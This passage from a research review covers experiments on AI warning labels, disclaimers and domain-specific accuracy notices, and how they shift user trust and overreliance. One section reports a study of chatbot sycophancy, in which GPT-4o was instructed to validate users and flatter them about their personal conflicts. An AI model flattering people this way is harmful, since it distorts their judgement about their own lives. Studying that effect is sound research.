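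The question turned out to be too hard for the tutor. Consulting it lowered students' marks by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Students who saw reminders lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for those who did not, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Since the tutor's help on this question was mostly bad, anything that made students rely on it less would have reduced their losses. The experiment therefore can't show whether the reminders helped students tell good advice from bad or only made them less willing to use the tutor.

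*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the standard warning with medical students using ChatGPT to reach a diagnosis. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, the warning made no difference to how the students took the advice.

### When people can see the mistake themselves

General warnings did better in a task that people could do without help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants practised until they could diagnose an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a picture of a tissue sample. They then classified 60 samples with a recommendation from an imaginary AI for each, and 25 more without it. The AI was right on 50 of the 60, but always wrong on one mixture of cells that was close to half dark and half light.

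In the first experiment, 175 students were told either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 198 people recruited online all read that AI can help reduce human error, and half also read that such systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the instructions.

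| What participants read | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on equally hard samples where it was right | Errors on its weak spot later, without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 2: AI can reduce human error | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 2: The same, plus the warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |

In the second experiment, people who read the general warning made fewer mistakes by following the AI's advice, and no more errors where its advice was right. They were also less likely to keep making the AI's characteristic mistake once they no longer had its help. In a third experiment, people who had read a warning still made more errors with the AI's help than people who worked alone.

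In Vicente and Matute's study, the group told "20% wrong" made fewer mistakes than the group told "80% correct", but the difference was well within chance. Their data therefore don't establish their conclusion that emphasising errors protects people better than emphasising accuracy. The clearest difference in the first experiment was between "20% wrong" and no figure at all, and it was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. Vicente and Matute also cite two earlier studies by Kim and Song, in which a performance figure lowered people's trust and acceptance by about the same amount whichever way the researchers phrased it.

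The warning probably worked because participants could look at the cells themselves. Working alone, they were right about 95% of the time on samples as hard as those the AI always got wrong. By the formula in the discussion of labels, following the AI 10 percentage points less often on its weak spot would raise accuracy there by about 9.5 points. A similar warning could do harm on the law-school questions, where participants alone were right 36% of the time and the advice was right about 50% of the time. Following all the advice 10 points less often would lower accuracy by 1.4 points.

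The shop owner's situation with ibuprofen is closer to the logic questions. She can't tell from the answer that it is wrong, and a general warning may leave her worse off if she falls back on her own opinion.

### A warning about flattery

Some warnings describe a specific way an assistant goes wrong. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested a warning about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them. In a preregistered experiment (with hypotheses and analyses recorded in advance), 2,610 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

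One group saw no label. The others saw a banner with one of three texts above the whole conversation. The first text said only that the chatbot was AI and not human. The second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third also said that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit labels slightly lowered people's trust (by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations), their sense that the chatbot was objective, and their willingness to use it again. But the explicit labels did not reliably make people feel less in the right about their conflict, or more willing to apologise and make amends.

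The title makes a stronger claim than the results support. The explicit labels reduced people's sense of being in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than their 0.11 effect on perceived objectivity. The researchers had decided beforehand that effects below 0.15 were too small to matter, but the margins of error on those two estimates extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The explicit labels had an estimated effect close to zero on willingness to make amends.

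This experiment comes closest to testing warnings on a question like the shop owner's about leaving her husband. Nobody can mark advice on such a question as right or wrong, so the experiment measured influence rather than overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that labels affect what people think of the chatbot, whereas flattery may influence people by making them feel understood. None of the labels made people feel less understood.

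### Warnings about health

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of warnings tied to one domain. The preregistered study of 500 American adults compares the usual one-line disclaimer with several minutes of structured information about risk.

The researchers assigned each person to one of five groups. The baseline group saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat window. The other four groups read a series of cards before the chat. Each card had the name of a risk, a brief explanation, an example from a conversation about health and a note on what was wrong with the AI's reply. In one example, a user wrote that "my partner and I" were thinking of starting a family, and the AI answered as if the partner were a husband.

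Two of those four groups read about the general risks of language models, and the other two read about risks specific to using the models for health. In each pair, one group also read cards explaining why the risks arise, for instance that a model generates text by probability and that its sources are hard to trace. People had to spend at least five seconds on each card, rate its importance, say whether they already knew about it, and write a short reflection at the end of each set.

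Everyone then read the same five conversations about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, with answers from GPT-5.2. Finally, they rated their trust in AI assistants for health information, their comfort using a chatbot or a search engine for each kind of task, and their confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot.

On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.13 in the baseline group and 2.73 among people who had read any of the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than the general ones, even though both sets used examples about health. The explanations of causes lowered it by an estimated 0.21, but this effect was not statistically significant on the researchers' main test.

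Reading the cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot, although the researchers had predicted it would. Confidence was 3.97 in the baseline group and 3.85 among people who had read the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had answered two quiz questions about language models correctly became somewhat more confident after reading the cards, and people who dislike effortful thinking became less confident.

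The cards also shifted people from chatbots towards search engines, more for some tasks than others. The shift was 0.29 standard deviations for medical questions and 0.30 for help in living with a condition such as arthritis. It was 0.25 for therapeutic support, just short of statistical significance. The shifts for lifestyle advice (0.11) and companionship (0.07) could have been due to chance. Companionship was the only task for which every group preferred a chatbot to search.

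People lowered their opinion of chatbots more for factual tasks than for companionship, which looks like functional specificity. The evidence is indirect, though. The researchers tested each task separately, without testing whether the shifts differed from each other, and the margins of error for medical questions and lifestyle advice overlap widely. Scores on every part of the trust questionnaire also fell by a similar amount, including people's willingness to share their address and phone number, which has little to do with whether medical answers are correct.

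The experiment's main limitation is that it did not measure whether people followed wrong advice. Participants did not have to accept or reject any answers, and the researchers did not mark the five conversations as right or wrong. A fall of 0.4 points in trust could mean that people would follow fewer wrong answers, follow fewer right ones, or behave much as before. Earlier experiments found that trust ratings predict behaviour only loosely.

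Zhou and colleagues call the effect a correction of miscalibrated trust because the people who knew least about language models had trusted them most, and their trust moved closest to that of people who knew more. But people who know what a language model is can still trust its medical answers too much or too little. The researchers would need to know how often those answers are right to call the change a correction.

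The comparison also can't separate the effect of the warning's content from the effect of the effort people put into it. The baseline group did not use the cards, while the others spent minutes rating and discussing risks before being asked about trust, which may have hinted at the expected answer. No chat product could ask users to do that much before each question.

The reflections people wrote after the cards help explain why their confidence stayed flat. Many concluded they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. One wrote that the unreliability "seems to make it useless or require a structured way of using it". Others drew the wrong lesson from the examples, including one who believed the AI could retrieve a real person's medical records.

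### Saying what cannot be answered

An out-of-scope warning appears when a user asks a particular question. The closest experiment to this is in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), although it concerned the limits of charts rather than the limits of an AI's knowledge.

The researchers showed 316 people how an AI had scored applications for a higher credit card limit, with a chart explaining each score. One type of chart showed how much each fact about the applicant had added to or taken from the score. The other showed how the score would change if one fact, such as the applicant's debt, were different. People can use each type to answer only some questions. The second, for example, cannot show which fact mattered most.

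Some participants saw only the chart. Others could question a chatbot, which told them when their question went beyond what the chart could show, and why. A third group had a chatbot that did the same and then showed them a different chart that answered the question. Everyone then took a ten-question test without the chatbot, in which the correct answer to six questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

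| Help before the test | Unanswerable questions recognised, first type of chart | Second type of chart |
|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot states the chart's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot states the limits and shows a chart that answers the question | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Stating the limits raised recognition of unanswerable questions by 21 points for the first type of chart and 18 for the second, but people still missed at least half of these questions. With the first type of chart, their accuracy on answerable questions also rose, from 67.6% to 79.2%, so they did not simply learn to reply "cannot tell" to everything.

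Acting on a warning about an AI's competence is harder than judging whether a chart contains a piece of information, which anyone who understands the chart can check. When an assistant warns that nobody has validated it on combining medicines, its answer may still be right, and the user has to weigh that doubtful answer against her other options. Participants in this experiment never had to decide whether to take advice. They also spent six or seven minutes with the chatbot and had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants, which is closer to a lesson than to a notice on a screen.

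The bottom row of the table is the more useful result for a designer. People became better at recognising the limits of a chart when they also saw where to find the answer. A notice might likewise help people recognise an assistant's limits better if it names a pharmacist or a reliable drug-interaction checker as well as stating what the assistant can't do.

### Advice on unfamiliar cases

Other experiments concern out-of-distribution cases, which are unlike those in a model's training data. Models are usually less accurate on these cases, so people should rely less on the model's advice there.

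In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin tested this question in a randomised experiment and found that people did not rely on a model any less when the cases were out-of-distribution. Han Liu, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan (2021) compared familiar and unfamiliar cases on three prediction tasks, two of which concerned how criminal defendants would behave. On familiar cases, people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone, and the difference shrank on unfamiliar cases, where the AI was weaker. Liu and colleagues tested interactive explanations rather than warnings, and these made the AI's help seem more useful but did little to improve people's decisions.

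Chiang and Yin returned to the problem in 2022 with short tutorials explaining that a model can do worse on data unlike its training data. Such tutorials can reduce overreliance, but Zhou and colleagues note that the effects of interventions like these vary with the task and the user.

In the best-known later experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic work, including a business problem they had designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI solved it, compared with about 70% of those who had GPT-4 alone and about 60% of those who also received some training in how to prompt it.

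The training evidently did not teach them to spot this kind of problem. In the consultancy's own account, even people who had heard that the tool could give wrong answers did not challenge its output. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites the study as a sign that experts, too, struggle to see where an AI is likely to perform poorly. Nobody gave these consultants a domain-specific warning that GPT-4 was weak on this particular problem.

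### Where a warning can fail

A warning prevents a mistake only if the user notices it, believes it applies to her, and has a better option than following the advice. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of users notice a warning, half of those think it applies to them, and half of those have a better option and take it. The warning then changes the behaviour of one user in eight. If 80% of users would have followed a wrong answer without the warning, 70% still will with it.

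Most of the experiments made their warnings hard to miss. Vicente and Matute put their warning on a separate screen, Zhou and colleagues made people wait on each card, and the sycophancy banner stayed in view throughout the conversation. The results therefore show how warnings affect people who have probably read them. A line of small text that people have seen hundreds of times is likely to have less effect.

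Researchers have little direct evidence on how fast people stop noticing warnings. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, varied the position of disclaimers on short texts about finance, medicine and AI, and reports signs that people had stopped noticing banners. The evidence is weak because the study had 52 respondents and position made no significant difference. The claim rests on average ratings of 3.11 and 3.12 for how much "the disclaimer" had influenced people, but the 3.12 comes from texts without a disclaimer, so the ratings can hardly have measured the effect of one.

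The argument for expecting people to ignore warnings is stronger than that study. Bo, Wan and Anderson point to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually prove unfounded. Suppose an assistant is right on 94% of coding questions and 68% of questions about combining medicines, and a user asks it 90 of the first kind and 10 of the second. A general disclaimer would appear on all 100 answers, and about 9 of them would be wrong. A warning shown only on answers about medicines would appear on 10, and about 3 of them would be wrong. The second warning is justified far more often, so she has less reason to ignore it. It leaves about 5 wrong coding answers without a warning, but she can catch many of those by running the code.

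People who notice a warning may still think it is meant for someone else. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for their result, citing the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Some readers of Zhou and colleagues' cards reasoned this way. One wrote that "none of these are of large concern to me personally", but worried about other users. Another objected that the AI in the examples gave much worse answers than any they had used, and a third attributed the difference to paying for ChatGPT.

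One of Todkar's respondents said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and so increased confidence in the information. This is a single remark, but it suggests that any assistant that warns about its own limits may reassure people instead of making them more cautious.

Tying a warning to a domain should help most here, because a notice about combining medicines is harder to dismiss as somebody else's problem when the user has just asked about combining medicines. The health-specific cards also lowered trust more than the general ones. But *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* points out that none of the experiments it reviewed compared a subject where errors are likely or serious with a safer one, so they can't show that people examine an answer more closely because of its subject. Zhou and colleagues' later experiment compared tasks, but only within health.

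The last difficulty is that users may have no better alternative to the AI's advice. People classifying tissue samples could rely on their own eyes, but people answering logic questions could only retry problems they usually got wrong. Many users would also rather not check the advice themselves. The Canadian students asked for citations, statistics on the tutor's accuracy and a list of the course material it handled well, in effect a request for domain-specific disclosure. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes "are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

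Research on other kinds of warning suggests that warnings about chatbots might work better if they told people how to respond. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers, which found that messages about danger generally work, and work better when they include such advice. The response to a smoking warning is obvious, but a chatbot warning has to include it, and it differs by domain. People might run the tests on a piece of code, ring a pharmacist about ibuprofen, or see a free legal advice service about a contract.

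Sometimes the shop owner's back hurts when the pharmacy is shut. If a warning only made her doubt the assistant, she still wouldn't know whether to take the ibuprofen. A notice not to take it until she had spoken to a pharmacist would give her something safe to do in the meantime, though she would spend a night in pain even if the ibuprofen would have been harmless.

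## Does labelling one domain change trust in the others?

Suppose a developer adds a warning to answers about medicines but not to answers about code. The warning may also change how much people trust the code. The shop owner might trust it less, reasoning that an assistant that gets medicines wrong probably gets scripts wrong too (carry-over). Or she might trust it more, reasoning that the developer warns people wherever the assistant is weak, so code without a warning must be good (implied endorsement).

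### What she could reasonably infer

Suppose she expects the assistant to be right 80% of the time in both domains, is equally unsure about both figures, and then learns that its accuracy on medicines is 50%. How far her estimate for coding should move depends on how strongly she thinks the two accuracies go together:

New estimate for coding = old estimate for coding + r × (figure for medicines − old estimate for medicines)

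Here r is the correlation she believes exists between the two accuracies. If r is 0.35, her estimate for coding falls by 0.35 × 30 = 10.5 points, to 69.5%. An r of 0.35 is within the range of 0.30 to 0.43 that Biswas and colleagues estimated for carry-over between tasks. If she thought the two accuracies were unrelated, her estimate would stay at 80%.

Her reasoning is sound, but it can still make her estimate for coding less accurate, even though the label has corrected her trust on medicines. If the assistant is right on 94% of coding questions, she used to underestimate it by 14 points and now underestimates it by about 24. Labelling every domain removes the need to guess. If she sees 94% for coding and believes it, she has no reason to infer anything more about coding from the figure for medicines.

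The same user can illustrate implied endorsement. Suppose she thinks the AI is either strong (90% accurate) or weak (50% accurate) in each domain, with a 75% chance of being strong, which again averages 80%. Learning that it is weak on medicines raises her estimate of the chance that it is weak on coding from 25% to 51%, and her estimate of its coding accuracy falls to 69.5%, as before. But she also notices that coding has no warning, and she thinks the developer would have added one if it had tested coding and found it weak. The more likely she thinks it is that the developer tested coding, the more the missing warning reassures her.

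| Chance, in her view, that the developer tested coding | Chance that coding is weak | Expected accuracy on coding |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 42% | 73.0% |
| 60% | 30% | 78.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 86.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 90.0% |

Her trust in the code falls if she puts that chance below about 68% and rises if she puts it higher. One person can make both inferences at once, so an experiment might find no change in trust because the two effects cancelled out.

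### Mistakes that spread

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people react strongly to a machine's errors. In three of its five studies, participants forecast how well business students had done, using application data such as test scores and essay quality. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result each time. Others saw only human forecasts, both kinds, or neither. All of them then chose whether their bonus would depend on the human's forecasts or the model's. In the other two studies, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and human errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

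In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was also true, as a group, of the 741 people who saw both the model and the human perform, although 83% of them saw the model do better. In the first study, watching the model lowered people's confidence in it from about 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. Watching the human's larger errors did not reliably lower confidence in the human.

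This shows that people lose a lot of trust in a machine when they see it make mistakes at a task. Each participant saw only one task, so it doesn't show that they would also trust the machine less on others. The participants also watched individual forecasts miss, which may reduce trust more than reading an accuracy percentage does.

People don't avoid algorithms in general. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. They also cite earlier research in which people preferred their friends' recommendations to a computer's for books, films and jokes, so willingness to use a machine already differs by subject. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts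 even slightly. The shop owner can edit a script or ask for another version, so a few errors may deter her less than they deterred people who had to accept or refuse a model outright.

Other experiments tested directly whether distrust spreads. In *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* reports four experiments in which people generalised from an AI's error to other AI systems more than they generalised from a comparable human error. This was apparently because they think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. If distrust spreads between separate systems, it should spread at least as easily between two domains of one assistant, which share a name and a chat window.

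These experiments were about errors and poor performance, not labels. The closest evidence on warnings comes from the health cards that Zhou and colleagues tested, which lowered every part of people's trust by a similar amount.

The effect is probably smaller than the 10 points in the example, because the range of 0.30 to 0.43 partly reflects people's general opinion of AI. In the same experiment, a 60-point difference in accuracy on one task changed people's starting beliefs about the next by only about 5 points. At that rate, learning that the AI is 30 points less accurate on medicines than they expected would lower people's trust in the code by 2 or 3 points.

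### What a missing warning seems to mean

Implied endorsement has been studied most in news. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) starts from a formal model like the one above. A reader starts with estimates of how likely a headline is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it, and how often they make mistakes. Whatever those estimates are, a warning should lower her belief in that headline, and the absence of a warning on other headlines should raise her belief in them.

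In one experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a tag reading "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Participants who saw no tags rated 22.0% of the false headlines as accurate. Those who saw tags rated 18.7% of the tagged false headlines and 22.9% of the untagged false ones as accurate, so the tags lowered belief in the tagged headlines by 3.3 percentage points and raised belief in the untagged false ones by 0.9 points. About a fifth of the participants who were asked thought that fact-checkers had verified the untagged headlines.

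The second experiment, with 1,568 people, put a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of 16 false headlines and measured which ones people would consider sharing. The stamp cut sharing of the marked headlines from 29.8% to 16.1%, but sharing of the unmarked false ones rose to 36.2%. Because three quarters of the false headlines were stamped, sharing across all 16 still fell, from 29.8% to about 21%.

A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on 12 of the 16 true headlines and was told that headlines without a stamp were unchecked. In this group the implied endorsement disappeared, and people were slightly less willing to share unmarked headlines than people who saw no stamps. This is the strongest experimental support for labelling every domain, or at least for marking the untested ones as untested.

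A later test found a similar pattern with labels that don't indicate whether a claim is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States social media posts with true or false claims, illustrated by real or AI-made pictures. Labelling the AI-made pictures "AI-Generated" made people slightly better at rejecting the false claims shown with them (84.9% against 82.1% without labels), but also less likely to believe the true ones. It also made them more likely to believe false claims shown with unlabelled human-made pictures. People treated the label as evidence about the claim as well as the picture, and their overall ability to tell true claims from false ones (d′) fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41, a barely significant difference.

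Some experiments with warning tags have not found this effect on unmarked items, and some interventions have had the opposite effect. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite work by Hoes and colleagues in which three measures against misinformation also made people more suspicious of authentic information.

Headlines also come from many publishers, so one false story gives readers little reason to doubt the next, whereas an assistant's answers all come from the same model. In the second experiment, participants had read that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, but the shop owner doesn't know which domains her developer has tested.

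### The unlabelled items in the weak-spot experiment

One experiment on AI advice may show implied endorsement. Cabrera and colleagues concluded that their notes about the AI's weak spots made people rely on it more on the items without notes. They attribute this to the notes confining the AI's errors to a predictable group, which makes it look more reliable everywhere else. The extra reliance was justified in that study, because the AI was right on nearly all the items without notes.

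The evidence for implied endorsement is thin. On the 20 unlabelled hotel reviews, people who saw the AI's answers without notes were about 14 points more accurate than people working alone, and people who also saw the notes were about 21 points more accurate. The relevant comparison is between the groups with and without notes, and their 7-point gap was not statistically significant. On satellite images, the gap between those groups was about one point. With only about 25 people per group, the results are compatible with implied endorsement or with no effect.

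### Credit for admitting a weakness

A warning might also raise trust in the other domains by making the developer look honest. In a 2006 meta-analysis of two-sided advertising, which includes points against the product, Martin Eisend found that these admissions made the source more credible. The logic is that sellers would rather not mention their faults, so one who does is probably telling the truth about the rest. If the shop owner reads that the assistant is poor at advising on combining medicines, she may be more willing to believe the developer's figure of 94% for coding.

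Cornelia Pechmann's research on two-sided advertisements, published in 1992, found that admitting a fault helps most when the fault usually goes with a virtue, as when a high calorie count suggests a creamier ice cream. This corresponds to a negative r in the formula above. Someone who thinks of her assistant as a specialist coding tool might take its weakness on medicines as a sign of focus, and with an r of −0.35, her estimate for coding would rise to 90.5%.

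Admitting a fault in one domain can raise trust in the others only if people believe the developer chose to admit it. A warning about medical advice is unlikely to raise trust much if it looks as if lawyers wrote it. I also know of no reason to expect a big effect from a general disclaimer, since every assistant has one.

### Marks of approval

If a developer labels every domain, the high figures on the strong ones work much like certification marks, which raise trust but can also make people less careful. In a 2007 experiment by Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon, clear warnings about a website's privacy practices led people to disclose less personal information, except when the site also displayed a privacy seal. Similarly, a "94%" beside an AI's coding answers might weaken a warning about its medical ones, for example when a script for a pharmacy's website also calculates doses.

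A trust mark can also mislead when undeserving applicants can get it. Benjamin Edelman found that websites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of online trust seals, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. TRUSTe checked applicants only lightly, and dubious sites had good reason to apply. An AI developer who chooses which domains to test and report has a similar incentive to pick those where its system does well.

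The "TRUE" stamps in the headline experiment raised sharing of the stamped headlines from 40.9% to 46.0%, which did no harm because those headlines were true. A high reliability figure for a domain would probably also make people rely more on the AI's wrong advice there, which is the drawback of labelling every domain.

### Adapting to the user's trust

A system could track the user's trust and respond to it, rather than predict how a label will affect trust in other domains. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Each participant worked through 30 problems in the usual two-step design, with a simulated AI that gave an answer and its confidence. After learning the correct answer to each problem, participants rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

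Doctors' trust in the AI predicted the errors they then made. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. These percentages cover only cases where the doctor and the AI initially disagreed.

The adaptive version gave an argument for the AI's answer when trust was low and an argument against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance, but not under-reliance. The groups were small, with 30 lay people or 20 doctors in each, and the "up to" figures are the best of several results.

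The method has two problems for an assistant that covers many domains. First, it needs to know the user's trust, which Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer accurately from behaviour, so they had to ask after every problem. Second, it responds to whether trust is high or low, rather than whether it is too high or too low for the domain. If a label has correctly lowered the shop owner's trust on medicines to 50%, a system that treats this as low trust would start arguing for its own answers about ibuprofen and undo the label's effect. To avoid that, it would have to compare her trust with its accuracy in each domain, which requires the same test results as the label.

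### Which effect is stronger

The evidence leans towards a warning about one domain lowering trust in an assistant's other domains. Experiments in which people dealt with more than one AI task or system mostly found that distrust spread. The clearest evidence for the opposite effect, in which unlabelled items gain trust, comes from headlines and pictures, which don't share a single source as an assistant's answers do. But the fall in trust is likely to be a few points, not ten, and a prominent warning could instead raise trust in the other domains if users assume that everything without a warning has passed a test.

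An experiment that only compared a warning on medicines with no warning could not settle this, because the two effects would partly cancel. It would also need to remove the implied endorsement. One way, based on the headline experiment, is to tell some participants that nobody has tested the assistant on coding, so that they don't take the missing warning as a sign that it is reliable there. The table gives the trust in coding that the worked example predicts for a user who, without being told this, thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer tested the assistant on coding.

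| Shown about medicines | Nothing shown about coding | "Coding: not tested" | "Coding: 94%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| "50% correct" | 78% | 69.5% | 94% |

The fall in the middle column comes only from carry-over. The fall in the left-hand column is smaller because implied endorsement offsets most of the carry-over. If the right-hand column showed any fall, labelling every domain would not be enough to stop distrust from spreading. The "not tested" notice might itself alarm people, but it appears in both rows, so it would not distort the comparison between them.

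Participants would see the notices, answer some medical questions, and then get coding advice that was sometimes wrong. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two groups in the share of advice followed would take about 400 people in each, or 2,400 for all six, if that share has a standard deviation of 25 points across individuals. With 25 people per group, only differences of about 20 points or more would be likely to show up.
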